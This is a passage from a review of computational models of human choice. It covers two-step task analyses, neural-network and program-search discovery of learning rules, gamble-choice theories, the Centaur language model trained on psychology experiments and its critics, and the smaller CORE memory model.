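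They also simulated two kinds of agent that were purely model-based but had a false belief about the task. One believed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed. The other learned quickly after a common transition, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly after a rare one, with a rate of 0.2. The standard analysis classified both as a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. It misclassified the second kind because a reward after a common transition makes that agent much more likely to repeat its first choice, while a reward after a rare one makes it only slightly more likely to switch. Averaged over both transitions, reward encourages repetition, which is the usual sign of model-free learning.

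*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concluded that people told enough about the task choose with little or no simple model-free influence, and reported evidence that many participants in such experiments misunderstand the task. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), by the same researchers, showed that the opposite error is also possible: under certain changes to the design, a purely model-free agent produces the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

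There is good evidence for model-free learning, at least in people who receive no explanation of the task. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified two-step task without describing how it worked. In the first session, the volunteers tended to repeat choices that had just been rewarded and showed no clear sign of taking the transition between steps into account. After three sessions of 300 trials each, only ten of them showed significant planning. The researchers also tested three models of a model-based agent with false beliefs about the task, and all three fitted the behaviour worse than the traditional models.

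They then explained the task to 41 volunteers who were not yet planning, and 21 of them began to plan, compared with one of 16 who heard no explanation. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whom earlier studies had described as deficient in planning, benefited from the explanation about as much as healthy volunteers did. The experiment is good evidence that people can behave like model-free learners when they have to work out the rules from experience, although three kinds of false belief are a small sample of the ways someone can misunderstand a task.

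Good instructions may not remove model-free behaviour altogether. Another group repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people and again found a mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour, even after leaving out anyone who had failed a question about how the task worked. Some researchers have therefore kept the two-step models and added to them. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* (2025) is one example, intended to describe choices better while keeping the models easy for others to use. Adding a tendency to repeat choices deals with one known source of error, but the model would still need to include a participant's belief that one of the symbols is unlucky, and other participants may have misunderstood something else.

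## Letting neural networks and program search find the learning rule

Collins found evidence of a habit-like process by looking at which wrong keys people pressed, and her model may be missing something else. A flexible neural network can estimate how much a model is missing before anyone knows what is missing. Researchers have also used such networks to find which assumption makes a theory less accurate, and some now use language models to write the replacement.

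### How much of a choice is predictable

When a model predicts choices well above chance but far from perfectly, the remaining errors may come from randomness in the subject's behaviour, which no model could predict, or from a pattern that this model can't represent. Its score doesn't distinguish the two. To find out, a researcher can train a recurrent neural network (RNN) on the same choices. An RNN keeps a list of numbers called its state. After each trial it computes a new state from the old one, the latest choice and the latest reward, then turns the new state into a probability for each option. Training adjusts the formulas for both steps, so the state can come to hold almost any summary of the past, including the values a delta rule would compute.

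If the network predicts held-out choices better than the hand-built model, the hand-built model has missed a pattern. Otherwise, either there is little left to find or the network had too little data to find it. The network's score is therefore a minimum for how predictable the subjects are, and more data or a better design may raise it. The score doesn't show what the missing pattern is, but one way to find it is to make an existing theory more flexible one part at a time.

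### Relaxing a theory of risky choice

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) did this for choices between two gambles. Earlier datasets covered fewer than 300 pairs of gambles, too few to train a network well. The team's public *choices13k Dataset* covers 13,006 pairs, and the study analysed 9,831 of them. The researchers fitted each model to about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others.

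Peterson and colleagues arranged the theories by strictness. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth Σ u(x)p, for payoffs x with probabilities p. Economists usually pick a formula for the utility function u, but Peterson and colleagues let a network learn the best-fitting curve. Prospect theory also replaces p with a learned weight π(p), because people may treat a 1 per cent chance as if it were larger. A looser class of theories allows a gamble's worth to be any function of its own payoffs and probabilities. The loosest allows the choice to depend in any way on both gambles together. If loosening a restriction improves predictions of new choices, the restriction was wrong for these people.

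| Model | Test problems in which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and π | 82.3% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The learned utility curve looked much like the ones theorists had proposed, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before. Letting the model use any function to value each gamble on its own reduced prediction errors more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory had, and letting the value of each gamble depend on the other reduced them most. The theories apparently went wrong by assuming that people judge each gamble separately. A prize of $20 may look large beside a gamble that pays at most $5, and small beside one that could pay $100.

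A second round of relaxation tested this idea. Predictions hardly improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved a great deal when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Adding the probabilities helped only a little more. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model with these features, the mixture of theories in the table. It has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, all close to classic forms, and small networks set how they are mixed for each pair of gambles. It predicted about as well as the unconstrained network with less data.

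The mixture also contains a special rule for pairs in which every payoff of one gamble beats every payoff of the other. It gives the worse gamble a fixed probability of being chosen, which the researchers estimated from the data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* gives reason to doubt that rule. The study compared several models and datasets and found evidence of bias in choices13k. When one gamble was clearly better, in this sense or a slightly weaker one, participants' choices were consistently too close to an even split. The study's proposed explanation is that their decisions were unusually noisy. The rule may therefore describe how carefully people answer online questionnaires more than how they weigh risks.

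### Giving the network a theory to start from

Peterson and colleagues also found that theories devised by people predicted better than their networks when the datasets were the size of earlier ones. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results from an earlier competition. Entrants received data on 210 choice problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The winner combined theory with machine learning, but a purely behavioural model came a close second.

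A model's score in the competition is about the number of people one would have to watch make a choice before their average predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7, and the entry without theory scored 15.2.

Both top entries relied on a model called BEAST. It assumes that people are drawn to the gamble with the higher average payoff and avoid options they would often regret choosing. It also includes four weaker tendencies. The winning team fed BEAST's predictions and measures of the separate tendencies into a standard machine-learning algorithm. Accuracy fell when Plonsky and colleagues removed either kind of input. The choice of theory also mattered, because on choices made without feedback BEAST alone scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory only 7.2.

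In the journal version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that this advantage persists with large datasets, even though BEAST alone fell behind Peterson and colleagues' best network as the dataset grew. On two large datasets, their hybrid predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data, and it transferred well to experimental settings it had not been trained on. If adding a theory improves predictions this much, the networks had not captured everything predictable in the choices. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky) combines theory and machine learning differently, by rewriting BEAST so that gradient descent can tune its parameters, as it does a network's.

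### The fault in the delta rule's design

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) applied stepwise relaxation to learning. They analysed 617,871 choices by 862 people, who pressed one of four keys on each trial and won between 1 and 100 points. Each key's average payoff drifted randomly from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points per step and a slight pull towards 50. Individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 4. Under the Kalman filter formula, the best learning rate for a key that someone keeps pressing settles at about 0.5. A delta rule with a constant learning rate is therefore a sensible way to do this task and a fair candidate for how people do it.

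The team fitted every model to the same 690 people, used another 86 to choose settings such as the size of the networks, and tested the models on the remaining 86. Their measure, which they call predictive accuracy, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices people made, not the share of choices it guessed correctly. A model that gives two successive choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, or 60 per cent, even if it rated the chosen key as the most likely both times.

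| Model | What determines a key's new value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL model | Fixed equation using the reward and the key's old value | 60.6% |
| Free-form updates | Any function of the reward and the key's old value | 60.8% |
| Context | The same, plus the old values of all four keys | 65.4% |
| Memory | The reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unconstrained RNN | No separate values; all choices and rewards processed together | 68.3% |

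Guessing at random would score 25 per cent. The gap between the best RL model and the RNN is larger than it looks, because it recurs on every trial. If a person's 150 choices had exactly these average probabilities, the RNN would assign the whole sequence a probability about 60 million times that assigned by the RL model.

The best RL model, selected from 48 variants, has a delta rule, a softmax, forgetting that returns the values of unchosen keys to a starting point, and a bonus or penalty for repeating the last choice. In the second model, Eckstein and colleagues replaced the equations for reward and repetition with small networks that received the same information. These networks could have learned, for instance, to ignore small rewards or exaggerate large ones, but they learned something close to the delta rule's linear update, and the score rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points.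 So the equations were about as good as that design allows. The design limited the model because it compresses everything a person has learned about a key into one number.

This conclusion applies only to the assumptions that the second model relaxed. That model still assumed that unchosen keys lose their value at a fixed rate, and that the tendency to repeat depends only on the last choice. Each later model relaxed both the part that tracks rewards and the part that tracks choices. In the context model, both changes contributed to the gain, so some of the improvement reflects habits of choice, as in Collins's account, rather than learning from reward.

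### What the memory does

In the RL model, a key's value both stores what the person has learned and determines the next choice. The memory model separates these two functions. One small network turns each reward into a value for the key just pressed. Its memory, a set of 32 numbers, affects how it does this but doesn't directly favour any key. A second network does the same for past choices, and the model adds the two results. The memory model is still much more restricted than the RNN. For example, its reward network receives no information about which key was pressed, so it has to treat all four keys alike. These restrictions don't appear to make its predictions worse, since it predicted as well as the RNN.

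Eckstein and colleagues then examined the trained model by feeding it chosen rewards and recording its outputs. Larger rewards produced larger values along an S-shaped curve, without a prediction error. The most important component of the memory controlled the steepness of the curve, and so how much difference a few points made. This component rose slightly after large rewards and fell slightly after small ones. Some other components tracked only the last few rewards, and others tracked the whole history. The same reward also produced a higher value late in a block than early on, which would make people explore at first and settle down later. The steepness component was related to how quickly people responded, although the model was not fitted to response times.

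The model lacks prediction errors partly because of how it was designed. Eckstein and colleagues simplified the reward network by removing the key's old value from its inputs, so the network could not have computed the usual prediction error. Their result shows that a model can match the RNN without computing that error. This is a serious problem for the claim that the task demonstrates incremental learning, but it doesn't show that people never compute the error.

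Simulations provide a separate test of the models. Suppose a key's payoff rises from 40 to 60 points in one case and falls from 80 to 60 in another. A delta rule with α = 0.5 and a starting value of 50 ends at 52.5 after the rise and 62.5 after the fall, so it is more likely to repeat the choice after the fall. People were more likely to repeat it after a rise, as though they expected the trend to continue. In simulations, the context and memory models reproduced this preference, but the RL model and its free-form version showed the opposite one.

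People also tended to press one key many times and then try all four in turn. They pressed the same key 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 7.5 in the memory model's simulations and 4.5 in the free-form RL model's. They tried all four keys in four trials more often than any of the three hybrid models did, though the memory model came closest.

The most serious alternative explanation is that people differ. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, whereas psychologists normally fit an RL model to each person. A network with a memory can adapt to each person based on their early choices, but an RL model with fixed parameters cannot. Eckstein and colleagues ran further analyses that they say rule this out as the explanation of their main results, though they accept that it may contribute. Later work on the same data supports them. Kasenberg and colleagues fitted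 parameters separately for each person, and their best programs still beat a hand-built model by 5.8 percentage points.

### Networks small enough to read

A memory of 32 numbers is hard to inspect directly. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, looked for the smallest network that could still predict well. They fitted networks to individual monkeys, rats and mice in three kinds of task with two options. In two of the tasks, two units (a state of two numbers) were enough for the best or nearly the best predictions, and in the third, four were enough. These networks predicted better than all of the more than 30 classical models tested, including Bayesian models with the task's structure built in.

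A network with one unit stores one number but can update it in complicated ways. Networks with one or two units have about 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the classical models. A one-unit network is small enough that its whole behaviour fits on a single chart. The chart plots the change in L after each kind of trial against L before the trial, where L is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the left option over the right. L is 0 when the animal is indifferent and 2 when it picks left about 88 per cent of the time.

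In a simple delta rule, a reward on the left changes L by α(L* − L), where L* is the preference the animal would reach if such rewards continued for ever. With α = 0.3 and L* = 2, the change is 0.9 at L = −1, 0.3 at L = 1 and zero at L = 2. These points lie on a straight line with a slope of −α, so a curve on the chart indicates that the learning rate depends on the animal's current preference. A Bayesian learner's chart looks different because the learner barely changes its preference when the option it thinks is worse pays off once, and it treats a failure on the left exactly like a success on the right.

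The chart for one monkey mostly resembled the delta rule's. Surprising rewards changed its preference a lot, and failures moved the monkey towards indifference. But the lines were curved, and the monkey's bias towards one option depended on whether it had been rewarded. No classical model included either feature.

The two-unit network for this monkey departed more clearly from a standard model. After a failure, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary RL model, it predicted nearly as well as the two-unit network. Improving an ordinary model in this way is probably the best use of such networks, because a psychologist could have written down the final model and other researchers can test it without a network.

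The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject before they beat the classical models, but people in experiments often do only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all subjects' choices, then trained a small network for each subject to imitate the large network's probabilities. For one mouse, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. It also means that each small network partly reflects how other subjects behaved. For human tasks, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, so interpreting them requires statistical summaries as well as a chart.

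The same charts can be used on artificial agents. Ji-An and colleagues trained a network to earn as much reward as possible in a two-step task. Earlier researchers had interpreted the behaviour of such agents as model-based RL, but the trained agent's chart looked much more like the chart for Bayesian inference. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* also starts from networks trained to do a task well, but adds human limits. Without these limits, the networks found an optimal strategy that people don't use. The network whose responses most resembled people's had all the limits inferred from human behaviour, including a processing bottleneck and a limited working memory.

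### Evolving short programs

Kasenberg and colleagues' tool, DataDIVER, produces models that are computer programs, so there is no network to interpret. Each program takes the latest choice and reward, updates its variables, and outputs a probability for each option. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, creates new programs by editing existing ones. The tool fits each new program's parameters to the subjects' choices, scores its predictions on sessions left out of the fitting, and mostly picks high-scoring programs for further editing. After 100,000 steps, the resulting programs predict well but are long and repetitive.

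In the second stage, the language model tries to shorten the programs while their scores stay above a minimum. The researchers set three minimums, at 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the way from the hand-built model's score to the best program's. The tool measures complexity by Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard a program is to understand:

effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × N log₂ n

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different operations and different quantities in the program, and n is their sum. N₂ is the total number of times quantities appear, and N is the total number of times operations and quantities appear. On average, programs with the lowest minimum took 59 per cent of the effort of the hand-built models, and nearly all the discovered programs still predicted better than those models.

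The researchers applied the tool to five datasets, each time evolving programs on half the subjects and testing them on the other half. The table gives results for the longest programs, which the tool had optimised only for fit.

| Dataset | Gain over the hand-built model, in percentage points | Compared with an RNN |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | 5.8 | 0.9 worse |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | No clear difference |
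| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 better |
| Monkeys, three pictures | 0.47 | 1.0 better |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 better |

The large improvement appears only in the human data, which Eckstein and colleagues also used. For the animals, the hand-built models were already close. The RNN predicted the monkeys' behaviour worse than the hand-built model did, probably because the dataset was small. This also shows why a network's score is only a minimum for how well behaviour can be predicted.

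The programs still contained new ideas about the animals. The flies' learning rate changed over time, and in the best-fitting programs it depended on how often the fly had recently chosen an odour. In the rats' two-step task, most programs included both model-free and model-based values, but the researchers could usually delete the model-free ones with little or no loss. This agrees with Feher da Silva and Hare's doubts about model-free learning in people, though these rats had much more practice than a typical human participant.

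### Patterns predicted from the programs

In Kasenberg and colleagues' simplified account of the human data, each reward overwrites the value of the key just pressed, and the values of the other three keys drift towards the average of recent rewards. Suppose someone presses the first key twice and wins 90 points and then 50. The key's value is now 50, and the 90 affects only the average, which raises the values of the other keys. The latest reward should therefore encourage people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards should encourage them to switch. A delta rule predicts that all recent rewards from a key encourage repeating it. The researchers checked the rewards from the ten previous trials and found the pattern their simplified account predicts.

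Eckstein and colleagues had already found part of this pattern in the same data: people prefer a key whose reward has just risen, so a high reward two trials ago makes them more likely to leave it. The new account extends the effect to ten trials and gives a simple mechanism for it.

The other prediction came from a rule in two of the programs. Most models assume that the tendency to repeat a choice builds up with use and fades gradually, but in these programs it could drop to zero after a single trial on a different key. If people do the same, then after a long run on one key and one press of another, they should be less likely to return to the first key than a standard model predicts. In the data, the chance of returning immediately rose with the length of the run up to about five presses and then fell. In simulations of the hand-built model, it mostly kept rising.

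This is impressive for a method designed only to predict the next choice, but both checks used data from the experiment that had produced the programs, and a model that fits a dataset well will tend to share its less obvious features. The second check is also less independent than it appears, because when the researchers combined the best ideas from several programs into one, they chose this forgetting rule for how well it reproduced people's returns to earlier runs. Kasenberg and colleagues say the real test is to predict the results of new kinds of experiment, including ones that disturb the relevant part of an animal's brain.

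The overwriting rule has better support, from three lines of work. Collins reached a similar view of human learning using a different task, and Eckstein and colleagues' memory model also does not use incremental updates. The results of Eckstein and colleagues and of Kasenberg and colleagues are not fully independent, because both studies used the same data and had three researchers in common.

### The theory that remains

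Neural networks do make fewer structural assumptions than classical models, as Ji-An and colleagues say, and Kasenberg and colleagues fairly contrast their approach with the older "theory-first" practice. But both methods involve theory, for example when researchers decide what information a model receives. These models all receive choices and rewards, and sometimes facts such as which picture is new. They do not receive the instructions, the time since the last trial or what the subject was looking at. If one of these affects behaviour, its effect will appear in the model as an effect of past choices and rewards, or as noise.

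Any measure of complexity assumes something about what makes an explanation simple. Counting the equals sign as an operation, the delta rule Q = Q + α(r − Q) has a Halstead effort of about 84, and the overwriting rule Q = r about 2.4. A search that minimises effort will therefore prefer overwriting whenever the loss of accuracy is tolerable. Halstead effort is also calculated only from a program's text, so the arithmetic inside a ready-made function, such as one that computes a variance, adds little or nothing. All nine simplified programs for the monkeys adjusted their choices using the variance of the options' values, which a different measure might have rated as complex.

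The language model also introduces existing theory, because it was trained on the psychological literature and was sometimes instructed to add an idea "commonly used in the literature". Variable names such as "learning rate" and "q-values" make its programs easy to read, but they can mislead readers about what the programs do. The programs for the human data appeared to update the chosen key's value incrementally, like a delta rule, until the researchers automatically deleted parts of each program, measured the loss, and found that overwriting the value would do just as well. The search had kept the longer version, so the complexity measure did not produce the overwriting rule.

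Choice data can also leave an ambiguity that no search can remove. Under the softmax rule, only the differences between values matter, so adding ten points to every option's value doesn't change the predicted choices. In another dataset with four options, Ji-An and colleagues found that rewards sometimes lower the values of unchosen options, while in Kasenberg and colleagues' programs, large rewards raise them. The people may have behaved differently, or the two methods may use different zero points to describe similar behaviour.

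Finally, the experimenter chooses the task. Eckstein and colleagues paid their participants by the hour with no bonus for points, so the long runs and the tours of all four keys may partly reflect what people do when little is at stake. The programs for the five datasets also differ considerably, although psychologists have often used similar models for all of them. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the tasks may call on different mental processes. But people, monkeys and flies each did only one task, so the differences could come from the species, the task or the kind of reward. Training one large network on many experiments at once is an increasingly popular alternative, but Kasenberg and colleagues criticise it for putting prediction ahead of understanding.

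## One model fitted to many experiments

The networks and programs in the previous section each describe behaviour in a single task. A model of how people choose among four keys does not predict how they sort cards, or whether they would take a small payment today over a larger one next month. The cognitive scientist Allen Newell complained in 1973 that psychology was piling up isolated findings, each with its own model, and called for unified theories. Researchers have recently pursued this aim with two models, each with one set of parameters fitted to more than a hundred experiments. Centaur is a large language model retrained on human choices. CORE is about 150,000 times smaller, and its designers built it from what they regard as established psychological principles.

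### How Centaur learned from transcripts

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) began by transcribing 160 published experiments into English. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including instructions, choices and feedback. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks ranging from bandits to memory tests.

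The team then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept these parameters fixed and added a small trainable correction to each layer. A layer that turns 8,000 numbers into 8,000 others has 64 million weights, but a correction that reduces the 8,000 numbers to eight and then expands them back to 8,000 needs only 128,000. The corrections came to about 100 million parameters, or 0.15 per cent of Llama's total. During training, the model received the full transcripts as input, but the team adjusted the corrections only to make the participants' responses more probable.

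They trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, and on experiments not in Psych-101. The table shows their results converted to the measure that Eckstein and colleagues used for the four-key task, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to people's choices.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before retraining | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
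| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Bandit task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The cognitive models are standard ones for each task, such as prospect theory and various reinforcement learning models. Centaur outperformed them on new participants in all but one experiment.

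Some of the new tasks were close to familiar ones. Psych-101 included the two-step task as a story about spaceships, and the new version was about magic carpets. Psych-101 also included bandit tasks with two options and with more than three. The logical reasoning task was less familiar, and Centaur predicted better than Llama on it but still poorly. Its questions came from the American law school admission test, which offers five answers per question, so random guessing would have scored 20 per cent if the experiment kept that format. Centaur also reliably beat Llama in five of six other new experiments, on topics such as moral dilemmas and economic games.

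Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Each model used one set of parameters for all participants, so only the language models could adjust to each person. Networks with a memory had the same advantage in the four-key task.

### What information the predictions use

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model that sees someone's earlier choices can also predict later ones without using anything about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested for this by altering the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer J, or deleted everything except the participant's choices.

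Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with misleading ones. Given only the choices, it beat them on two. On every task it did best with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. They nevertheless concluded that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with choices alone is the most troubling, because a model given no information about rewards cannot learn from them. The other two are weaker evidence. A transcript without instructions still includes what each choice earned, and in one task also what the rejected option would have earned, so a careful reader could work out much of the task. Ignoring the order to press J isn't clearly a mistake either, because Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and the participants in these transcripts never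 received that order.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices. When they removed the history of choices, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models in some tasks. Similarly, when Centaur's own team gave it each problem separately, without the person's earlier answers, it only matched the cognitive models. They tested this in two experiments, one on gambles and one on payments at different dates.

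A broader test gave more favourable results. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments and measured how much of the predictive gain over guessing remained in eight of the models.

| What the model reads | Share of the gain that survives |
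|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague phrases such as "some points" in place of details | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

In most of these experiments, then, the models depended on what participants saw and earned. A model that lacked this information could still do as well as guessing, so scores below zero mean that the altered text misled the models. But part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar wording, and a model trained on choices alone might do better.

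Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur if they gave it a larger correction. But on 18 experiments absent from training, bigger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model not trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend these models for estimating how predictable people are in familiar kinds of experiment, but do not regard them as theories of cognition.

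### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

In all the tests so far, the model received the person's actual choices from every earlier trial. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own choices, and a model that predicts well can still fail badly at this.

Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. The person picks left 50 times and then right 50 times. A model that ignores rewards and repeats the last choice with probability 0.95 gives 98 of the 99 later choices a probability of 0.95. Its score, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives those 99 choices, is 92 per cent, even though it gives the only switch a probability of 0.05. In simulation, the model switches about once every 20 plays regardless of reward, and on average picks the better machine only half the time.

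Binz and colleagues ran some simulations with Centaur. In the horizon task, participants make four instructed choices between two options and then either one or six free ones. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, Centaur's simulated participants ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as real ones seem to.

People in the horizon task explore more when they have six choices left, because they can use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues did not find this effect when they simulated Centaur's choices. An agent can earn as many points as people do without exploring this way, but the two studies are still hard to reconcile completely, because Binz and colleagues had also reported a human-like amount of uncertainty-guided exploration in Centaur.

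In a task like the slot-machine example, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the machines changed, and some runs never switched. The choices it predicted came from a simulated delta rule, so this part of the study compares Centaur with a model of people. The third task, which was absent from Centaur's training, was to sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors on it than people do.

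Jeffrey Bowers, who had criticised Bayesian models with Davis a decade earlier, looked for simpler failures. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur had faced no severe tests and lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. O'Grady (2025) reports some of their results in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and prompts could make it respond in one millisecond. These are fair tests of the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment expressible in natural language, though they are odd ones for a model trained mostly on choices.

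Marcel Binz told O'Grady that researchers could use Centaur to develop experiments on a computer before recruiting participants. This would be valuable, but it requires Centaur to accurately simulate experiments that nobody has run, and there is little evidence that it can.

### Whether prediction explains anything

Some critics would object to Centaur even if its simulations improved. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour "sans cognition" because it proposes no mental mechanisms. They contrast it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-established systems that specify mechanisms for memory and learning and apply them to many tasks. Such theories all rule out some behaviour, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur could presumably learn that pattern from suitable data. If Centaur predicted badly, it would be unclear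 whether the data, the training method or the network was at fault, and the failure would not refute any claim about the mind.

In a follow-up, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur has performed only one task. It reads the start of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, and the 160 experiments merely supply different stories. This describes Centaur's situation well, but the conclusion depends on how one describes a task. Every computerised experiment could also be described as one task, turning patterns of light into key presses, but that would not show that people use the same mental process in all of them. To find out whether Centaur processes different transcripts in different ways, researchers would have to study the network itself.

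Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal states to predict brain activity in people doing the two-step task, and the predictions were more accurate than those made from Llama's internal states. Orr and colleagues reply that both the brain and the model must reflect the task somehow, so a correlation between them reveals little about mechanism. The predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which supports this objection because that area controls the right hand, and participants were pressing buttons with their right hands. The result may largely reflect how well Centaur predicts which button they would press.

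In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model's fit to human behaviour is evidence that it shares human mechanisms. They gave five general language models information about the two-step task, without training them on Psych-101, and reported that the models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. The comparison is rough, because they estimated each model's choice probabilities by asking it for the same decision 150 times. They also checked Centaur against a list of mechanisms that people supposedly use in this task, and it met requirements worth only a sixth of the total weight. But the list includes model-free learning from prediction errors, and Feher da Silva and Hare doubt that well-instructed people use it much.

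Centaur's designers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. The designers' original article, however, describes turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step. It also gives their best answer to the complaint about explanation, by showing how a model nobody understands can improve one that people can read.

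The demonstration used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, with an AIC of 181.7, but Centaur's was 72.5 (lower is better). The team then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, but one of those ratings came from a better expert.

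Suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. The suggested rule favours B by three ratings to two. The team replaced it with a weighted average of two scores. The first counts all ratings equally. The second gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A leads on that score by 1.125 to 0.875. The new model so gives A a better chance than the suggested rule does. Its AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

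This model can be written in one line and is a specific hypothesis about how people combine ratings. The team used Centaur to identify which choices were predictable, much as Peterson and colleagues had used a network trained on gambles. The team compared the models on the same choices that had led to the change, so the hypothesis still needs to be tested on new data.

### CORE's memory

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, now describe Centaur as a black box themselves. Their new model, CORE (contextual retrieval and encoding), has 452,608 parameters and no previous training on ordinary text. They fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from Psych-201, a larger collection of transcripts that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The choices come from the collection's 137 experiments,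 from 62 studies, in which people responded by pressing buttons.

CORE converts each transcript into phonemes, the units of speech sound, and represents each phoneme as a list of 128 numbers. These lists pass through six layers. Every layer has a memory H, a table of numbers that is empty at the start of a session. From its current input x, the layer computes a key k, which determines where in the memory to write, and a query q, which determines what to read. It then takes four steps:

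1. Forgetting: multiply the contents of H by factors α between 0 and 1.
2. Prediction error: compute e = x − Hk, the difference between the input and what the memory returns for the key.
3. Encoding: add βekᵀ to H, where β is a learning rate.
4. Retrieval: read out Hq, add it to the input and pass the sum to the next layer.

After the sixth layer, the model turns the result into a probability for each button.

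The first three steps amount to the delta rule with forgetting. Keys have length 1, so encoding changes what the memory returns for k from Hk to Hk + β(x − Hk). Suppose the memory returns 0.6 for some key. With α = 0.9, forgetting lowers this to 0.54. If the input is 1, the error is 0.46, and with β = 0.5 encoding raises the returned value to 0.77. Unlike the delta rule in a bandit model, CORE computes a new α and β from the input at every phoneme, with separate values for different features. It can therefore learn to forget more when the text indicates a new game.

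### Removing the parts one at a time

Binz and Schulz tested CORE on 597,873 choices from sessions they had left out of the fitting. They also trained versions with one component removed, and a Transformer with the same number of layers. The table again gives the geometric mean probability of people's choices, calculated from their totals.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| CORE | 64.5% |
| Storing inputs instead of prediction errors | 64.0% |
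| Word fragments instead of phonemes | 63.7% |
| No forgetting | 63.0% |
| Small Transformer | 57.7% |
| One layer instead of six | 54.6% |
| Centaur | 52.2% |

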